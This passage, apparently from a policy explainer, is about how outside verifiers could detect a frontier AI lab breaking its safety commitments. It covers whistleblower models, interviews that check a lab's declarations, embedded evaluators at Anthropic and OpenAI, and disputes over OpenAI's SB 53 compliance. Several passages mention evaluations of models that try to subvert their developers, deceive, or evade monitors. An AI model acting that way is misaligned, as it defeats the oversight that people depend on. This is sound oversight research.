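Each fact alone is consistent with the lab having kept its promise, so none of the three employees has much reason to believe there was a violation. An employee who knows all three facts and what the framework requires almost certainly has good reason to believe there was one.

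The difficult case is when employees know only two of the facts. The evaluator and the engineer together know that staff are using an untested file, but the update might have been small enough to need no test. If nine in ten of the lab's updates are that small, they are mostly guessing that this one needed a test. Their suspicion is much more reasonable if the engineer has also noticed that c37 is far better than a91. The act doesn't define reasonable cause, so a court would have to decide how much evidence is enough. Reasonable cause requires less than proof, so an employee who turned out to be wrong because the chips had been less busy than usual could still have been protected.

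The employees also have to talk to each other to get this far, and SB 53 gives that conversation little protection because the engineer is neither the evaluator's superior nor a covered colleague with authority to investigate. If the lab forbids evaluators to discuss test dates outside their team, it might be able to discipline the evaluator for mentioning them at lunch, even though it couldn't punish a well-founded report to the attorney general. The evaluator would be safer asking a safety officer who can investigate, which is easier at a lab that accepts informal questions, as Anthropic says it does.

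An employee can need less help from colleagues to report a danger than to report a breach. If the evaluator tests c37 in June and finds that it gives expert help with making a biological weapon, SB 53 would probably protect a report of that danger, even if the evaluator knows nothing about dates or earlier training. If the engineer sees the same answers in the coding assistant, section 1102.5 would protect a report only if the engineer had reason to think the lab had broken a law. The federal bill could protect the engineer even if no law had been broken, as long as the lab had failed to respond properly to the danger. The planner would have no danger to report, because the planner sees only chips and budgets.

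## How an outside verifier can use partial knowledge

These three employees may never contact a regulator, but a frontier lab has hundreds of others. If many of them know that something is wrong, it's reasonable to hope that somebody will eventually talk. In a split breach most of them don't know, so a verifier probably has a better chance of finding the breach if it asks employees about the few facts they do know.

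### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose *n* people know about a breach, and each reports it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Baker and colleagues counted 287 names in the published list of GPT-4 contributors, which leaves out Microsoft's staff. If each of those people had a 1 percent chance of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 percent, but it would drop to about 5 percent if only five of them understood the breach. Later projects listed more contributors, with 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, but the total matters much less than how many people understand the breach, which may be none if the breach was unplanned.

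The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues rarely do, because they work under the same managers and saw what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose that at half of all labs nobody dares to report, while at the other half each person has a 2 percent chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 1 percent, but the chance of hearing from at least one of 287 people drops from 94 percent to about 50 percent, while the chance of hearing from at least one of five people hardly changes.

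People may also leave the reporting to each other. If each of the 287 people expected somebody else to report, and so had only a 0.017 percent chance of reporting, the group would be no more likely to produce a report than five people with a 1 percent chance each.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, published a model of this kind that includes time. The chance that a secret has come out after *t* years is

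*L* = 1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

*N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is now each person's chance of leaking it in a year. Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each one did.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
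|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4 |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

With these estimates, 287 people who all knew about a breach would have a 0.1 to 7 percent chance of exposing it within a year, far lower than 94 percent.

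Grimes chose figures that make secrets look easy to keep, to show that huge conspiracies such as a faked moon landing would have come out even under those assumptions. For PRISM, Grimes counts the NSA's entire staff, but accepts that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception should count. If only 300 people had known about the programme, the same calculation would make *p* about a hundred times higher.

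Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects to the use of whole-staff totals and to the sample. All three secrets in the sample came out, so they can't show how many others stayed secret, and the estimates of *p* could be too high. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that a person can take part in a conspiracy without realising it. The errors from the staff totals and the sample push the estimates in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger, so a verifier shouldn't rely on any particular value of *p*.

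Readers also criticized the mathematics. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), Richard Tol noted that statisticians had published models in 1972 for risks that change over time. In Grimes's original model, the chance that a secret has come out can fall as the people who know it die, although an exposed secret can't become hidden again. A later paper by Grimes, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, corrects this by adding up the risk over time. The correction makes little difference for a breach that lasts a few weeks, because the number of people involved hardly changes in that time.

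Hagen's discussion of who exposed the three secrets is more useful to a verifier. Frederic Whitehurst revealed fraud at the FBI laboratory that he had not taken part in, and Peter Buxtun came across the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service. Edward Snowden discovered the NSA's surveillance but had not helped plan it. So potential witnesses include people who merely come across the facts, and their number depends on who has access to which information. But a witness also needs somebody who will listen. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them for years.

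A verifier can try to raise *p*. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members lose little and gain a lot by speaking out. Legal protection reduces what they lose, and money can increase what they gain. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such rewards might well persuade one of the five people who understand a breach to report it, but they wouldn't prompt a report from an evaluator who doesn't know anything is wrong.

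Waiting for someone to talk is also slow, and Hagen notes that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed. A lab that broke a 14-day promise, for example, would have what it wanted from the breach by day 15.

### Checking a declaration with the people who know

Baker and colleagues suggest having employees check the lab's declarations about their own work, which they can do without recognising a breach. They designed this method for agreements between rival countries, where a government might try to silence witnesses, so some of the precautions are stricter than a single company would normally need.

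The procedure starts with a declaration specific enough to be proved false. For every model that staff use, the hypothetical lab might have to state the file's hash, when its tests ended, when staff first used it, and how much training it had after its last test. The verifier receives a hash of the declaration, so it can later confirm, without reading the claims, that the lab showed employees the same ones it made elsewhere. Someone could crack the hash of a bare date by trying every date in the year, so the lab should add a long random number before computing the hash.

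Next, the verifier selects staff who ought to know each fact, since a random sample may miss them. Suppose 12 of the lab's 600 technical staff know when Kestrel's tests ended. A random sample of 30 has a 46 percent chance of including any of them, while a request for three members of the evaluation team is certain to reach someone relevant. The lab could send the wrong people, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking publications and social media, testing whether people have the knowledge their role requires, and asking whether the team is a plausible size. An impostor sent by the lab could also report the deception.

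The employees then visit a building that the verifier controls, perhaps near the lab's offices, because the lab could be monitoring their computers. The lab sends staff there regularly, and every visit lasts the same amount of time, so nobody can identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. An employee sits at a computer that shows the relevant part of the declaration. One representative of the lab and one of the verifier stay in the room, but neither can see the screen or the keyboard.

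The verifier can show the employee a statement from the declaration on a screen and ask whether it is right. It can also ask an open question, such as when the tests on Kestrel ended, and compare the answer with the declaration. The open question is probably better for dates, because an employee who has just read the official date may start to doubt their own memory.

As in the Heron example, a detailed declaration that hides the breach will contradict something one of the teams knows. For instance, if the lab declares that c37 had only 4 percent more training than a91, the planner can object.

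A mismatch doesn't prove anything until somebody follows it up. If the verifier checks 200 facts and honest employees misremember 2 percent of them, it will find about four mismatches at a lab that has done nothing wrong. Kestrel's approval looked late because two clocks were set to different time zones, and a tired evaluator could give the date of the wrong test. The next step is to ask for the record behind each disputed fact.

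### Which staff would know, and whether they would lie

Baker and colleagues list several kinds of witness besides the officials behind a violation. Specialists who helped to fool the verifier's technical equipment would know about any of the three types of violation. For the other witnesses, the types they would know about vary.

| Violation | Other staff who would have information |
|---|---|
| False declaration about a model's training, outputs or tests | Researchers and engineers who worked on the declared activity |
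| Undeclared work in a known data centre | Researchers and engineers who did the work, or who altered permitted work to hide it; staff who manage the computing cluster |
| Undeclared data centre | The same kinds of researchers and engineers; construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips and energy; finance, procurement and legal staff |

The Kestrel case belongs in the first row, which has the fewest kinds of witness. A false test date might involve only the evaluation team, whereas a hidden building involves electricians and invoices. The verifier at least knows where to find the evaluation team. The second row includes people who may not know that the changes they made to their work were meant to hide something, so they are good people to ask about those changes.

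A verifier is much more likely to learn the truth by asking people than by waiting for a report. Suppose the lab has misstated a date, and each of three evaluators has a 50 percent chance of telling the truth about it when asked. If they decide independently, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one will, compared with 5 percent when a verifier waits for one of five informed people to come forward. One manager could brief all three, so their decisions may not be independent, but the manager would have to tell them which date to give. The evaluators, to whom the date had looked innocent, would then know that the lab was hiding something and could attest that its declaration was false.

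Compartments and loyalty might still lead every accomplice to lie, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. Compartments reduce the number of people who can contradict a given claim, and if only one person knows a date, the verifier depends entirely on that person. Training, rewards and a culture that respects whistleblowers might help, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these would overcome a determined effort by the developer. They rate the effectiveness of both whistleblower programmes and interviews as unclear.

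### Signatures, interviews, auditors and code review

Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify a halt to some AI research includes several that could find a split breach, or miss it.

Scher models signed statements from several divisions on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law under which chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their company's financial reports and face criminal penalties for false statements. Signed statements take few resources, but a highly competent adversary could defeat them. Penalties could make them more useful in a split breach. An engineer who has to sign that staff use only tested models will probably just sign if there is no penalty, but one who could get into serious trouble for being wrong has a good reason to ask the evaluators about c37 first.

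Unlike a signed form, an interview lets a verifier follow up on an odd answer. Inspectors already have a right to interview staff at facilities covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, though an official in the room could discourage the researcher from speaking. Baker and colleagues warn that accomplices may lie well. Polygraphs would not help much, since scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool.

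Auditors who work at the lab full time could compare records while a breach was still going on, which matters for any promise that lasts only two weeks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher thinks that requiring companies to keep records and hand over a selection on request would be easier and more acceptable to them, but would give weaker evidence. The verifier would also need to know already what to ask for, whereas a resident auditor might notice on the 14th that the coding assistant had improved overnight, and ask why.

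Scher thinks automated methods, such as having an AI review all of a developer's code, would work best for organisations that have declared themselves to a verifier, even though it is hard to confirm that the reviews are reliable. This makes sense for a ban on certain research, because the code can show what the research is. But the code that trained c37 would look like any other training code, so an automated reviewer would find that breach only if it could also read the test dates and access logs.

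Scher also proposes registering research plans in advance, which would help to distinguish accidental violations from deliberate ones. Once a lab has registered a plan, a violation means that either the reviewers misclassified the plan or somebody bypassed the process.

### METR at Anthropic

Labs have begun to let outside assessors work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the older practice of testing a model's final version shortly before release wasn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a lab uses a model internally, long before release. Many also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A tester who receives only the finished model can't tell when staff started using it.

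Outside testers also could not publish freely. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic gave the six-person team company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

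Redactions matter more for a split breach than for most findings, because redacting a single date may hide the breach. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, sensibly states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. A reader who can't see a date then at least knows whether it mattered to those conclusions.

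Amodei's original pledge gave embedded evaluators the job of verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments", as well as reporting incidents and assessing models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this pledge and answers its title question with a flat no. It argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

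Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, but six people is still a small team, and a company that grants access voluntarily can presumably withdraw it. The social ties seem less of a problem for checking whether a test ended before staff used a model, because a friendly assessor and a hostile one should find the same two dates in the logs, though friendship could still affect whether anyone thinks to check them.

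### Four assessors with four scopes

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) collects the terms of the assessments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI gives each assessor access based on what its evaluation needs.

| Assessor | Agreed work |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions during training, testing or internal use, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
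| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and a planned test of the company's monitors |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers |

Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for running the pilot without being forced to, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's part of the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to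 determine whether models can act against users.

These scopes can limit each assessor to part of the evidence, much as a lab's structure limits each employee. All four concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice, and none is a general check on whether the company keeps its commitments. Suppose a lab has promised to finish an alignment test before staff use a model. One assessor studies the quality of the test and sees that it ended on the 20th. Another studies internal use and sees that staff started using the model on the 12th. Both can do their jobs properly and still miss the breach, because neither has any reason to compare the dates.

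Limiting each assessor's scope has advantages. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, and a small team can learn more about one set of tests in that time than about an entire company. METR sets its own priorities within the one training run it covers. A lab could keep these advantages and still let assessors exchange basic facts, such as model names, file hashes and dates. It could also have one assessor check the order of events across all the others' areas.

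Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that staff have used an untested model since the 14th, Apollo can treat that as a lead and look for the access log. If the log is outside its agreed access, the finding depends on OpenAI's cooperation. But Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to attest to something, and explain how that limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to explain limits an essential part of the agreement. A refusal doesn't prove a breach, but it gives a regulator an obvious place to start investigating.

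Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising this work around the developer's own safety claims, which the assessor tries to verify or falsify. This is close to checking declarations with staff, and it could also solve part of the problem with scopes, because the claim would determine what the assessor gets access to. To check a claim that nobody used a model before its tests ended, the assessor needs the test dates, the access logs and the register of models, whichever teams keep them. A lab that refused to provide one of the three would have to explain how anyone could verify its claim without it.

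### Comparing promises with publications

Some checks don't require inside access. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the analysis, which is based on documents that OpenAI published.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI said that it would assign each new model a tier from one to three in each of four areas of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety reports for these three models contain none of the 12 tiers.

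OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance with the law. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer framework explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. OpenAI did assess the models under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The Midas Project answers that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control, so it can't fill that gap.

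The Midas Project has a strong case that the tiers are missing from the published reports, because anyone can check them. Whether OpenAI broke the law is harder to say. It might have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, in which case the answer depends on whether the framework requires publication. Forlini found it unclear why the tiers were absent. The people who wrote the framework for regulators may not have coordinated with the people who write safety reports for each release, which would itself be a small split breach, but this is a guess. An insider such as an embedded assessor could quickly narrow down the answer by asking which tier Astra received for loss of control and whether any document records it.

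An earlier complaint by the Midas Project shows how much can depend on wording. In February it argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI said this reading was wrong but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It held that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. Outsiders could read the framework but knew much less than OpenAI about what the model could do.

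This kind of comparison finds things that a lab promised to publish and didn't. It would not have found the Kestrel breach, because a lab publishes nothing when it updates a coding assistant for its own staff. Labs could make such comparisons more powerful by publishing a few facts about each model, including when its tests ended and when staff first used it. Any employee who knew one of those dates could then check the published date against it outside work.

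### When agents replace the witnesses

All methods that depend on staff get weaker as AI agents take over staff work. If automation cut the number of people who understood a breach from 287 to 20, and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of a report would fall from 94 percent to 18 percent.

Declarations also become harder to check when agents replace staff. In the Kestrel case, the verifier could question an evaluator, an engineer and a planner. If agents ran the tests, installed the update and scheduled the chips, one manager might be the only person to question, and that manager might also be responsible for the breach.

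Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including leaders, data centre workers and staff who oversee AI systems. To replace the missing witnesses, they also suggest requiring developers to train their automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Developers could remove or omit that training, but the people who chose to do so could report it. In a split breach, though, an agent that installs c37 may know no more about the test schedule than the engineer did, so it would have no reason to refuse.

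AI agents leave more records of their work than people do. An engineer may not remember in July what happened on 14 May, but an agent's transcript can show which file it loaded and who told it to. A verifier could check those records, if the lab keeps them and can't edit them. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people that way. But AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, so a verifier can't be sure it has found every agent that did relevant work.

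Labs could also deliberately keep some witnesses. If one named person had to confirm when a model's tests ended and a different person had to confirm each internal deployment, a verifier would always have at least two people to question, even if the lab employed few others.

### Trade secrets and staff privacy

Labs have real reasons to limit what outsiders see. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details about its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. An assessor with employee-like access learns many of these secrets, and could take them to a rival or have them stolen.

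Narrow questions expose much less confidential information. If 200 employees each answer five yes-or-no questions, the verifier receives at most 1,000 bits, about as much as a sentence or two of text, which is too little to contain a model or even much of a training method. Baker and colleagues would also have the lab and the verifier agree on which questions the verifier may ask, so that employees can tell the lab if the verifier starts trying to learn trade secrets. They would exclude any transfer of models, data or code unless technology protects its confidentiality. But a verifier confined to agreed questions may never ask the one that would reveal a breach. The main argument for embedded assessors, despite the greater risk to secrets, is that they can change their questions as they learn.

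The methods that intrude most on staff are those that watch everyone. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secured offices where they can't bring their phones, and Scher warns that people could misuse such tools for surveillance or political repression. Whistleblower programmes pose little of that risk. Asking an engineer which file the coding assistant loaded is also less intrusive, since it reveals nothing about the engineer's private life or opinions of the management. A verifier should rarely need to read anyone's messages to check a commitment about dates and files.

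An employee who contradicts a declaration still risks being identified. If the verifier questions three evaluators and then demands the record of Kestrel's test date, the lab can guess that one of the three disputed the date. Equal visits and private screens don't prevent this, because the follow-up request reveals what was disputed. The verifier can protect its source by routinely requesting more records than it needs. If it requests twenty and staff have disputed only one, the lab can't easily tell which answer prompted the request or who gave it.
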